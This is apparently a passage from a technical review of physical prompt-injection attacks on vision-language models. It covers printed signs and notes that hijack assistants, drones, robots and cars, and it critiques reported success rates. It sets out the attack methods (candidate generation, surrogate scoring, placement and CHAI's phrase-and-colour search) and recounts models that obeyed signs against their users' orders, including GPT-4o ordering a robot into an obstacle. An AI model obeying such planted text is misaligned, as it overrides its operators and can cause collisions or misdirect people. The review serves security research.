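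The attacker can place the object in the camera's view and knows the name of the system. But the attacker can't send it questions, see its pictures or find out what its users ask. The goal, slightly simplified, is to find the text

$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim P}\big[R\big(f(x\oplus t,\; p),\; y^{*}\big)\big].$$

Here $x\oplus t$ is the scene $x$ with the text $t$ placed in it, $p$ is a question drawn from the range $P$ of questions users might ask, and $f$ is the model's answer. $R$ measures how well that answer matches the attacker's answer $y^{*}$. This objective averages over questions the way EOT averages over views of a trigger.

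### Why a model may follow words on a wall

Unlike a false label, a printed instruction to answer "No" gives the model no evidence about the scene, so it works only if the model follows it. VLMs are vulnerable to this because developers train the language model to follow instructions, and the vectors encoding a sign enter the same context as the user's words.

NVIDIA shows a picture of a person whose T-shirt carries a line of code that prints a greeting. The model treated the line as a programming task and wrote the program. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reports success rates for image files with large purple lettering across the middle. The models gave the attacker's text instead of a description in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on which of 12 wordings the lettering used. Without the lettering, they described the pictures normally.

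*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation, based on experiments with text alone. A chat model receives text from several sources, including the user and its own earlier reasoning, with markers that identify each source. The researchers wrote text in the style of a model's reasoning, put it in the user's message, and measured how strongly the model's internal state represented it as reasoning. The forged text averaged 79% on this measure, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Rewriting the forged text in a neutral style lowered its score to 29%. Across 626 attempts to obtain forbidden answers, the success rate rose almost steadily with this score.

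If the same holds for images, a sign phrased like a user's request would influence the model more than its place in the picture warrants. This hasn't been shown, but it is consistent with the next experiment, in which the sign's wording made a large difference.

### The name experiment

Ling and colleagues told four models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese assistant) to use the name Nova and count the stoplights in a picture containing one of three texts. The first text was a plain instruction to answer "No". ChatGPT and Claude followed it, while Gemini and Doubao answered the user's question. All four models ignored the second text, which applied only to a model called Bob, and followed the third, which applied only to a model called Nova.

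The result for Bob is weak evidence about identity, because a model that isn't called Bob has no reason to follow an instruction meant for Bob. It is more informative to compare the plain instruction, which two of the four models followed, with the one for Nova, which all four followed, but these texts differ in their conditional form as well as in the name. A cleaner test would have addressed the same unconditional sentence to Nova and to Bob. Ling and colleagues call this a toy experiment.

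Larger experiments with text-only agents found a much smaller effect. In *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for such agents, using the right names for the model and its user raised attack success by only 1.9 percentage points, while wrong guesses weakened the attack significantly. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports 12.7% success without names, 14.3% with the model's right name, and 16.8% with both names right. A wrong model name lowered success to 11.1%.

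In these tests the name was a product name such as GPT-4o. In the Nova experiment the user's message had just assigned the name, which probably made it a stronger cue. Ling and colleagues also named every model Nova in the main PPIA experiments and put that name in the printed text, so their success rates apply to an attacker who knows what the system is called. An attacker could plausibly know the name of a commercial product, but is less likely to know a name that an assistant's owner picked.

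### From a hundred candidates to one sign

PPIA first has a language model write about 100 differently worded instructions, each containing the target's name and the answer the attacker wants. The attacker can't try them on the target, so PPIA uses a substitute model, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, to help choose among them.

A program pastes each candidate onto a picture of the paper bag and inserts the bag into a picture of the surroundings. It does this $K$ times per candidate, with random positions, sizes and rotations. The substitute model then reads the text in each picture. If the true text consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) $x^{*}_1,\dots,x^{*}_m$, and $x_{1:b-1}$ stands for the tokens already read, the score for one picture is the cross-entropy

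$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{b}\log p\big(x^{*}_b \mid x_{1:b-1}\big).$$

Suppose a harmless sign reads "fresh bread today" and each word is one token. In a clear picture, the substitute might give the three correct words probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90, for a score of 0.26. In a blurred picture, probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 would give a score of 2.81. The candidate's final score is the average over its $K$ pictures, which is 1.54 for these two. The attacker prints the candidate with the lowest final score.

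The formula has two side effects that Ling and colleagues don't discuss. It sums over tokens without dividing by their number, so it favours short texts. Four tokens, each read with probability 0.87, score 0.56, which is better than the 0.62 for twelve tokens, each read with probability 0.95. The sum also stops where the shorter of the two texts ends, so an incomplete reading can score better than a complete one. If the substitute reads only "fresh", the clear picture scores 0.11 instead of 0.26.

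The score measures whether a model can read the text, not whether the model follows it. Ling and colleagues tried all 100 candidates on ten models and found that those with lower scores generally succeeded more often, but they don't report how strong the correlation was. Their language test shows that legibility isn't enough. French uses nearly the same letters as English, yet switching to French lowered success from 98% to 24% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 92% to 18% for Llama 3.2 90B. GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 87%. They attribute the losses to training data dominated by English.

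The last stage chooses the place. CLIP stands in for the target's image encoder and processes a series of video frames of the scene. With $A_t^s$ for the final layer's attention to tile $s$ in frame $t$, averaged over the attention heads, the method computes

$$A(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t^{s}$$

and picks the tile with the highest average over the $T$ frames. It excludes places the attacker can't reach or use, such as the sky or the middle of a road.

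A tile always shows the same part of the room when the camera is fixed, but on a moving vehicle it may show a wall in one frame and a door in the next. The tile's average attention then doesn't identify a surface where something could be placed. In the one physical comparison, an attack using the same bag succeeded 70%, 82% and 87% of the time at three places with increasing attention, so placement helped, but the rate was high even at the worst place.

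### Ten models in two simulators

The first full tests took place in Embodied City, a simulated city, and Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes. Ling and colleagues wrote over 100 user requests of three kinds: questions about the scene, requests for a step-by-step plan, and navigation tasks. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the target word from the printed instruction.

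| Model | Questions (city / indoors) | Planning (city / indoors) | Navigation (city / indoors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% / 95% | 88% / 92% | 98% / 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% / 76% | 92% / 95% | 95% / 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% / 98% | 72% / 87% | 98% / 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% / 75% | 88% / 56% | 98% / 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% / 32% | 16% / 35% | 31% / 29% |
| Gemini 1 Pro, "latest" | 80% / 98% | 96% / 97% | 98% / 98% |
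| Gemini 1 Pro, version 002 | 98% / 98% | 98% / 97% | 98% / 98% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 88% / 98% | 98% / 95% | 98% / 96% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 64% / 73% | 52% / 67% | 44% / 79% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 92% / 76% | 72% / 64% | 73% / 71% |

The claim of more than 70% success "in most cases" holds, since 47 of the 60 rates are above 70%. Claude 3.5 Haiku accounts for six of the other 13. Ling and colleagues suggest that it reads text in pictures less well than the other models, but they didn't measure this, and it may instead have read the instruction without following it.

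These rates depend on a large sign. In the standard setting of the robustness tests, the bag filled 13% of the picture. A bag 30 cm wide and 40 cm high fills that much only if the picture spans about 1.1 by 0.8 metres, which puts an ordinary camera within about a metre of the bag. When the bag filled 9% of the picture, three of six models in the simulated city followed the instruction in fewer than 30% of cases. At 5%, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo still followed it in 69% to 84% of cases across the two simulators, but the other four models ranged from 0% to 39%. CAPatch's printed pattern, which also filled about 5% of the frame, had higher success rates than these at high video resolution, but the captioners were much weaker and the attackers had full access to them.

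Rotating the text 45 degrees in the picture plane lowered success to between 34% and 65%. Cisco found a similar weakness with instructions in image files. A 30-degree rotation roughly halved success for Claude, Mistral and Qwen3-VL but hardly affected GPT-4o, whose success rate was already low.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. In the table of robustness results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet starts at 98% indoors, higher than any of its three indoor rates in the main results. Llama 3.2 90B starts at 93%, compared with 64% to 76% in the main results.

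### A vehicle with a camera

For the physical tests, Ling and colleagues drove a small ground vehicle through an office, one floor of a building and an outdoor road area. Its camera sent pictures to a server, where a VLM chose one of six outputs: stop, turn left, turn right, move forward, step back or report the task as complete. The printed instruction succeeded in 80% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers don't report how many trials they ran, so a margin of error can't be calculated.

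Further tests varied one condition at a time. The table shows the overall rates next to those for distance and viewing angle.

| Model | Overall | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | Head-on | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 93% | 82% | 36% | 93% | 69% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92% | 98% | 77% | 21% | 97% | 78% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 99% | 89% | 28% | 98% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 98% | 96% | 85% | 31% | 99% | 71% | 9% |
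| Gemini 1 Flash | 98% | 92% | 76% | 17% | 95% | 82% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 80% | 81% | 50% | 5% | 67% | 53% | 3% |

Ling and colleagues describe the attack as "highly robust to variations in viewpoint". Their results support this up to 20 degrees, where no model lost more than 3 points, and to some extent at 45 degrees. At 60 degrees the attack mostly fails. The claim fits better in the simulated indoor scenes, where four of six models still followed the instruction in 63% to 76% of cases at 60 degrees.

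The attack also mostly fails at five metres. Ling and colleagues note that a larger sign should extend the range. A vehicle driving toward the bag will eventually get close enough for the text to be legible, but a fixed camera across a room will stay at the same distance.

Size alone doesn't explain why the attack succeeds less often at 60 degrees. A flat sign looks half as wide from that angle. Moving from one metre to two halves both its width and its height, yet the attack's success rate fell by at most 3 points on five of the six models. Ten volunteers rated the text's readability 3 out of 5 both at 60 degrees and at four metres, but the attack succeeded far more often at four metres (36% to 71% of the time). Squeezed letters seem to weaken the attack more than small ones do, although the distance used in the angle test isn't reported.

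Darkness mattered less, with success between 55% and 97% at night. On uneven grass, where the camera shook, success ranged from 25% to 55%. The object carrying the text had an inconsistent effect. Llama 3.2 90B followed 60% of instructions on a paper bag but only 5% of those on a screen, while the other five models followed instructions on a screen 98% of the time. Llama's overall rate of 80% is hard to reconcile with these results, since it reached only 61% in daylight and 67% head-on.

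### When the target word proves little

Counting every answer that contains the target word can overcount in two ways. The word may appear incidentally, as "no" does in "There are no stoplights". The model may also have given the same answer without the printed instruction. Ling and colleagues give "stop" as an example of a target, but it is one of the vehicle's six normal outputs, and a model that sees a bag one metre ahead might sensibly choose it. They give no rate for the same scenes without the sign, and they didn't test a blank bag, which would have been equivalent to the blank notes that Westerhoff and colleagues used.

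PPIA's weakest results can partly substitute for this missing control. The target word appeared in 0% to 8% of answers when the bag filled only 3% of the picture in the simulated city, and in 3% to 31% on the vehicle at 60 degrees. If the models often used the word by coincidence, these rates would have been higher. Even if all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 31% were coincidence, the correction used earlier for SceneTAP would only lower its head-on rate from 98% to 97%, so coincidence can't explain much of PPIA's success.

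The other problem is that a model may quote the sign without following it. An answer such as "I count three stoplights, and a bag in front of me tells me to say no" would count as a successful attack, even though it answers the question and warns the user. The low rates don't rule this out, because a model can only quote text that it can read. Quoting is unlikely when the vehicle has to output one of six commands, but it could inflate the rates for open questions.

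Other researchers have proposed stricter rules for counting successes. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, argue that many published success rates combine answers that an attack merely disturbed with answers that contain the attacker's target. PPIA already requires the target to appear in the answer. For one of its attack types, *AVERT* (2026) counts a success only if the attacker's text appears in the answer to the altered picture and not in the answer to the clean original. This excludes most coincidental matches, but an answer that only quotes the attacker's text can still count as a success.

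### Smart glasses and newer models

The PPIA tests used only models from 2024 or earlier. No one appears to have repeated the attack on newer models, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Devil in the Lens*. They placed printed instructions in indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses. Twelve VLMs, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, then answered questions about the photographs.

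Li and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the exact question but can guess its subject from the place. People beside an exit sign tend to ask for the way out, and people at the top of a staircase tend to ask whether the path is safe. The printed text names the expected question and supplies a false answer. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write candidate texts of at most 15 words, then selected among them by whether models gave the attacker's answer in digital trials. This criterion is closer to the attacker's goal than PPIA's reading score.

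Three of the six goals concerned decisions: blocking the answer, reversing an exit direction and denying a hazard such as stairs. The other three were to make the model use a toxic word, describe a person negatively and describe an event negatively. GPT-5.2 also judged the answers by stricter rules than PPIA's. For exits, the model had to give the wrong direction without attributing it to the printed text, so quoting the text didn't count.

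The distance columns below average over all six goals. The last two columns show single goals, in bright photographs taken within two metres.

| Model | 1 m | 2.5 m | Wrong exit direction | Hazard denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 67% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 29% | 23% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 30% | 54% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 29% | 17% | 96% | 62% |
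| GPT-4o | 26% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 26% | 14% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24% | 19% | 31% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 2% | 0% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 5% | 27% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12% | 7% | 35% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 5% | 4% | 19% |

Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 93% of the time at one metre in PPIA and 26% of the time here. The gap could come from the stricter scoring, the lack of an assigned name, the harder goals or the print size, and the two papers' results aren't enough to separate these factors. For a wearer whose assistant has no known name, 26% is probably the better estimate because it comes from realistic photographs and excludes answers that expose the trick.

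The rates differ widely between goals, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o never gave the wrong exit direction but denied the hazard in 62% of cases, while Gemini 3 Flash did the reverse. Nearly all the rates for single goals are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each is based on 26 answers, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of around 10%. The main tables also don't show how often the models made the same mistakes when no sign was present. But when Li and colleagues blurred the suspicious text as a defence, most rates fell close to zero, so the words must have caused most of the errors.

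Larger models were more vulnerable within both Qwen families. At one metre, the attack's success rate rose from 7% to 26% between the Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and from 29% to 67% within Qwen3-VL. In the SCAM photographs, where the notes carried single misleading words, the best models could read the note and still name the object. When the note contains an instruction, the same reading ability, together with more thorough training in following instructions, seems to make models more vulnerable. The attack's success rates were low against both Claude models, so this vulnerability isn't inevitable. Those low rates also make weak reading a less convincing explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku's resistance, although Claude Haiku 4.5 is a different model.

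All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, as do the four in another test that could easily be mistaken for a replication. In *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report success rates for what they call OCR injection of 79% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, 21% for Grok-4 and 14% for Claude Sonnet 4. The user asked each model to transcribe a harmful sentence in a picture, and the researchers counted compliance as a success. Because the user wanted the sentence copied, the result concerns refusal and doesn't show whether a sign can override a question.

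The developer tests closest to printed instructions involve models that operate a computer and see the screen as a picture. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 against attackers who refined their instructions over many attempts. Without extra safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded in 14 computer-use scenarios, compared with 7.14% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, where the model encountered the attack in a screenshot or in the text of a page, the rates were 3.70% for Opus 5 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8. With all safeguards on, no browser attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

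OpenAI tests pictures and injected instructions separately. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the image tests combine pictures with requests for forbidden content, while the injection tests place malicious instructions in third-party material that an agent encounters. Resistance to these injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update for the preceding models, also separates the two kinds of test and places the injected text in the output of software tools.

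Neither company appears to have published a test with a printed instruction in a photographed scene. Training against malicious web pages may help with signs too, but a camera assistant can't disregard all outside text, because its users often need it to read a sign and act on it. Resistance can carry over unevenly even between two kinds of sign. In the smart-glasses photographs, Claude Sonnet 4 never gave the wrong exit direction but denied the hazard in 16 of what appear to be 26 answers.

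## Signs that mislead robots, cars and drones

If smart glasses wrongly report that there are no stairs ahead, the wearer can still look down. A machine may have no such second check, because control software can turn a VLM's text directly into movement. In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a sign in the scene changes that text. Embodied AI is AI that controls a car, a drone or another machine.

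Their attacker can put a sign in the camera's view but can't touch the vehicle or its software. The attack is black-box, but the attacker can query the model beforehand and knows the system prompt, the instructions that define the model's task. PPIA assumes a weaker attacker, who can't query the target.

### Choosing the words and the colours

Write $\pi$ for a sign, meaning its phrase and its colours. CHAI searches for the sign that solves

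$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i^{t}\big],\qquad g(I;\pi)=(1-m)\odot I + m\odot a(\pi).$$

The pictures $I_1,\dots,I_n$ show the kind of scene the attacker expects, $p$ is the system prompt, and $f$ is the model's decision. The function $g$ pastes the sign into a picture. The mask $m$ is 1 where the sign goes and 0 elsewhere, and $a(\pi)$ holds the sign's pixels. The attacker wants the decision $y_i^t$ for picture $i$. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives that decision and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of pictures in which the sign works. The attacker uses one sign for all $n$ pictures, which makes it a universal trigger.

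A slight change of colour usually does not change this count, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Trying every sign is also infeasible, because ten phrases with any background colour and any letter colour give about $2.8\times 10^{15}$ possible signs.

CHAI therefore first narrows the possible phrases to a short dictionary, which had ten entries in the experiments. GPT-4 receives a summary of the task, the target's system prompt, the attacker's goal and a word limit, and proposes a short phrase. A program pastes the phrase into the pictures in high-contrast colours, queries the target model, and returns the result to GPT-4, which proposes another phrase.

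The second stage searches phrases and colours together, using the cross-entropy method. (PPIA's reading score is also a cross-entropy, but here the name refers to a search procedure.) It works as follows:

1. Divide the possible signs into regions $C_1,\dots,C_m$ and give each region a probability $\alpha_j$ of containing the best sign. At the start, no region has much of an advantage.
2. Draw a batch of signs at random according to these probabilities.
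3. Paste each sign into all $n$ pictures, query the model, and count the pictures in which the sign works.
4. Keep the signs with the highest counts.
5. Recompute each region's probability from the signs kept:

$$\alpha_j^{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}}\gamma_i\,\mathbb{1}[\pi_i\in C_j]}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}}\gamma_i}.$$

6. Return to step 2, and after a set number of rounds take the best sign found.

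The weight $\gamma_i$ corrects for the sampling by giving more weight to signs that the current probabilities made unlikely to be drawn. If four signs with equal weights remain, three from one region and one from another, the next round draws 75% of its signs from the first region and 25% from the second.

Burbano and colleagues count font, size and position as part of a sign's appearance. But to save queries, their searches varied only the colours, and for one task only the colour of the letters.

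### Three tasks with inserted signs

In the landing task, a drone in an emergency must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker's sign is on the crowded roof. The driving task uses DriveLM, a research system that answers a series of questions about six camera pictures before choosing an action. The attacker might want the car to keep driving while pedestrians are crossing. In the third task, a drone uses a system called CloudTrack to search for a particular police car. A detector finds the cars, and the VLM decides whether each one is the target. The attacker puts a label on a civilian car so that the VLM will mistake it for the police car.

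There were somewhat over a hundred pictures, all with digitally added signs. The drone pictures came from the CARLA simulator and the driving pictures from real streets. The targets were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model. The table gives the share of pictures in which the model made the attacker's chosen decision. The last column is for pictures not used in the search.

| Task | Model | No attack | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new pictures |
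|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Police car | GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Police car | InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 95.5% for the police car is higher than anything in its own results tables.

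In the no-attack column, InternVL picked the crowded roof in 15.5% of pictures, so it was an unreliable pilot even without a misleading sign. In the driving task, the correction used earlier for SceneTAP implies that CHAI switched InternVL to the attacker's answer in at least 36% of the cases where it would otherwise have answered differently, well below the uncorrected 54.7%.

CHAI did better than SceneTAP in every row, but unlike SceneTAP, it tries many signs on the target and keeps the best. For InternVL in the driving task, the 7-point gap is smaller than the paper's margins of about 13 points.

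In the paper's examples, "command hijacking" also covers typographic attacks that use a false label. The landing sign labels the roof as safe, and the sign on the civilian car names the police department. Only the driving signs give the model an instruction. The police label depends on the attacker knowing which car the drone is looking for.

These tests all involved single decisions about still pictures, but the researchers also flew a simulated drone toward two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed in the debris in 92% of runs when the debris-covered roof had a sign, even though the drone's height, angle and light kept changing. The flight path was the same each time, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

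Rain added with software left the attack's success rate against GPT-4o at 72% for landing on new pictures, but lowered it from 91% to 80% for the police car. Both rates for InternVL rose by about 10 points, which is probably noise. The evidence that the attack works in several languages is one example each in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, and Ling and colleagues' results with French give reason to doubt the claim.

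### Wording against colour

Burbano and colleagues separated the effects of wording and colour by running the attack with a search over only one of them. The driving rows here cover only cases where the attacker wanted the car to go forward, so they differ slightly from the earlier driving rows.

| Task | Model | Poorly chosen phrase, optimised colours | Dictionary phrases, plain colours | Full search |
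|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 26.0% | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| Driving | InternVL | 43.1% | 50.6% | 55.2% |
| Police car | GPT-4o | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Police car | InternVL | 40.5% | 84.9% | 92.5% |

Good wording in plain colours beat poor wording in the best colours every time. In the landing task, optimising the colours of a SceneTAP phrase gave 6.3% against GPT-4o, the same as SceneTAP itself. The 0% for the police car overstates the advantage of wording, because the test used SceneTAP's phrase only where SceneTAP had missed the best one. SceneTAP itself reached 77% on that task.

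Colour added between 5 and 18 points in five of the six rows, and 47 points for GPT-4o in the landing task. The 47-point jump is surprising, since Lu and colleagues found that changes in a word's appearance matter far less than changes in its meaning. Part of it may come from the test setup. The plain-colour condition used every phrase in the dictionary, so if the published rate is an average over all of them, the full search gained from picking the best phrase as well as from picking colours. Co-author Alvaro Cardenas says in UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, that the team is still trying to understand why the models behave this way.

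The researchers also tried an older kind of adversarial patch on the landing task, with full access to LLaVA-1.6's gradients. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture produced the unsafe choice 10% of the time, and one covering 64% produced it 40% of the time. They suggest that the model's step-by-step reasoning protects it from meaningless patterns. But they didn't report CHAI's results on LLaVA, and Fernandez and colleagues' patches often misled driving VLMs in simulation, so the comparison doesn't show that signs are generally stronger than patches.

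### One view or many

An attacker who knew which picture the drone would take could tune a sign to that picture alone. Burbano and colleagues tried this in the landing task with GPT-4o. The tailored signs succeeded 84.4% of the time on the pictures they were tuned to, compared with 72.8% for the universal sign. On new pictures, their success rate fell to 48.4%, while the universal sign's stayed at about 71%.

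This is overfitting, with the same cause as in patches optimised without EOT. The second pair of figures is the relevant one for a real attacker, who can't predict a drone's exact position. The new pictures showed other cities, but they came from the same simulator and involved the same choice between a crowded roof and an empty one.

### A small robot in a corridor

For the physical test, the team used a small wheeled robot with a front camera. A second robot blocked its way, so the right decision was to stop, but the attacker wanted it to go forward. The team photographed the scene from various positions and in different lighting, ran the search on those photographs, and printed the signs. They then attached a sign either to the robot in front or to something beside the path, and took new photographs with the first robot's camera.

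| Model | No sign | Sign on the robot in front | Sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

These are the shares of cases in which the model ordered the robot forward. The paper defines success as a collision, but it describes an evaluation on photographs and doesn't give the number of photographs or actual crashes. For the no-sign condition, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs, so there was no control with a blank sheet of paper. A blank sheet is very unlikely to make the model order the robot forward, and the rise from 4.3% to around 90% is too large for such details to explain.

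In one case, GPT-4o's written reasoning described the robot ahead and the sign on it, and correctly noted that the vehicle could hit walls or objects if it moved forward. The model gave the order to move forward anyway, on the grounds that the sign indicated it was "safe to move forward". A model's explanation doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, but here removing the sign also eliminated the error in nearly all cases.

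InternVL was harder to mislead than GPT-4o, and Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better ability to read text. That fits the smart-glasses results, in which larger models from the same family followed printed text more often. This resistance doesn't make InternVL safer for driving, because it would have hit the obstacle in 17.4% of cases even without an attack.

### When the operator has already given an order

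DriveLM uses an open question about what the vehicle should do. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, object that such a test shows only that a model can be tricked when answering a question. They tested what a model does when text in the picture contradicts a user's explicit order. They overlaid short texts in small letters in the corner of image files and counted an attack as successful if the model's plan was closer to the text than to the user's order.

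In a comparison of seven models, apparently on image editing, misleading text succeeded in between 0% (GPT-5) and 11.5% of cases. But GPT-5 also followed only 3.7% of helpful texts, such as a copyright warning, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. It could read the words in a separate test, so it seems to have ignored text in pictures altogether, which would be a problem in a machine that has to obey road signs. Chang and colleagues found the models more vulnerable in household robot tasks than in image editing.

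Their examples from physical settings show models both ignoring real warnings and acting on irrelevant text. A robot arm running GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint, then refused a harmless task because of words in a nearby artwork. In edited street scenes, a model told to drive ahead turned right because of a billboard and drove past a road-closed sign. The researchers also reproduced the rooftop attack on a Qwen model. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

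A larger test suggests that an explicit order protects a robot only against weakly worded notes. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a real robot workspace with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. The model had to put a fruit in the blue basket. A printed note on the table carried one of 20 misleading texts or, as a control, a friendly greeting.

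The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, and the greeting never did. The averages conceal an enormous effect of wording. Notes posing as orders from a system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never succeeded. (The blue basket stood in the middle of the row in every layout, so some of those labels may have pointed to the right basket.)

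The notes succeeded more often when the operator gave more detailed orders. When the operator spelled out the sorting rule, their overall success rate was 31.8% against GPT-4o and 41.2% against Gemini, compared with 19.2% and 21.3% under the simplest command. Samarakoon and colleagues explain that a stated rule gives the note something to overwrite. Notes meant to replace the rule had no effect under the two simpler commands, but succeeded in 38% of Gemini's trials once the operator had stated one.

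The models' written reasons mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. This allows a useful split of the success rate:

$$\text{ASR}\approx P(\text{mentions the note})\times P(\text{follows it}\mid\text{mentions it}).$$

GPT-4o noticed the note less often than Gemini (35.1% against 52.1%) but followed it more often when it did (76.7% against 56.4%). Qwen noticed the note 24.2% of the time and followed it in 20.7% of those cases. The noticing rates come from a keyword search of the stated reasons, so a model that read the note without mentioning it would count as not having noticed.

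The 5,670 trials provide less evidence than 5,670 independent tests would, because each combination of picture and command ran ten times at the setting with the least randomness. That leaves 180 different attack cases per model. The models also only wrote plans, which no robot carried out.

Vision-language-action models turn a picture and an instruction directly into motor commands, without a written plan, and several groups built patches to attack them in 2026. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures but steer the robot toward a chosen action, such as standing still. In simulation, the model OpenVLA failed its task in 23.5% of runs without a patch, in 39.5% with a harmless picture in the same place, and in 79.3% to 100% with the attack patches. The black-box version of the attack needed about 200,000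 queries per patch. In a demonstration with a printed patch, a real robot arm froze on its way to a bread basket, resumed when the patch was removed, and froze again when the patch was put back, but the paper gives no success rate for the arm. These patches contain no message for a bystander to read, and the robot produces no false sentence that an operator might notice.

### Cars on the road

The evidence from commercial cars concerns an older technology, the traffic-sign recognition found in many ordinary vehicles. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that printed signs could consistently fool one commercial system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to repeat such successes on four car models from best-selling brands, using patches meant to hide a stop sign or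 a speed limit. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed completely and two succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for other models.

One likely reason is memory. Wang and colleagues found that these cars commonly store a sign once they have recognised it and keep it until they have passed it. A hiding patch must therefore work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign, while a false sign needs to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability $q$ at each of $n$ independent moments, the chances are

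$$P_{\text{hide}}=q^{\,n},\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-q)^n .$$

With $q=0.5$ and $n=5$, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign succeeds 97% of the time. The gap is smaller in practice because real moments aren't independent. On the actual cars, the researchers tested only hiding. Still, a sign like CHAI's adds something to the scene, so this kind of memory would help the attacker.

Waymo's driverless taxis use a VLM. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two parts working together. One combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to react quickly. The other is a VLM trained using Gemini, which interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the same hybrid in the vehicles now on the road. According to Waymo's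 *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the VLM gives the driving system "hints" and is too slow for real-time control. A separate layer checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

On this account, the collision Burbano and colleagues produced would be hard to reproduce, because lidar would detect the obstacle regardless of the sign's text and the checking layer should reject a path through it. The small robot they used had neither lidar nor a checking layer.

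The car's distance measurements would not expose a false sign that only diverts or stops it. Lidar can't read the wording of street signs, and Waymo relies on its cameras for that. Its detailed maps would expose a false permanent sign, but the company gives a temporary stop sign as an example of something the car must handle on the spot. Waymo also says the VLM can prompt a different route when a vehicle is burning ahead, even though the lane is physically clear. A believable road closure notice might have the same effect.

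A person can stop Waymo's cars without deceiving them. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a man in Denver who immobilised dozens of them with cones, which the cars correctly treat as marking a no-go zone. Neither of Waymo's two posts reports a test of whether a false sign could send a car somewhere of the attacker's choosing.

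## Coloured light and thermal patches

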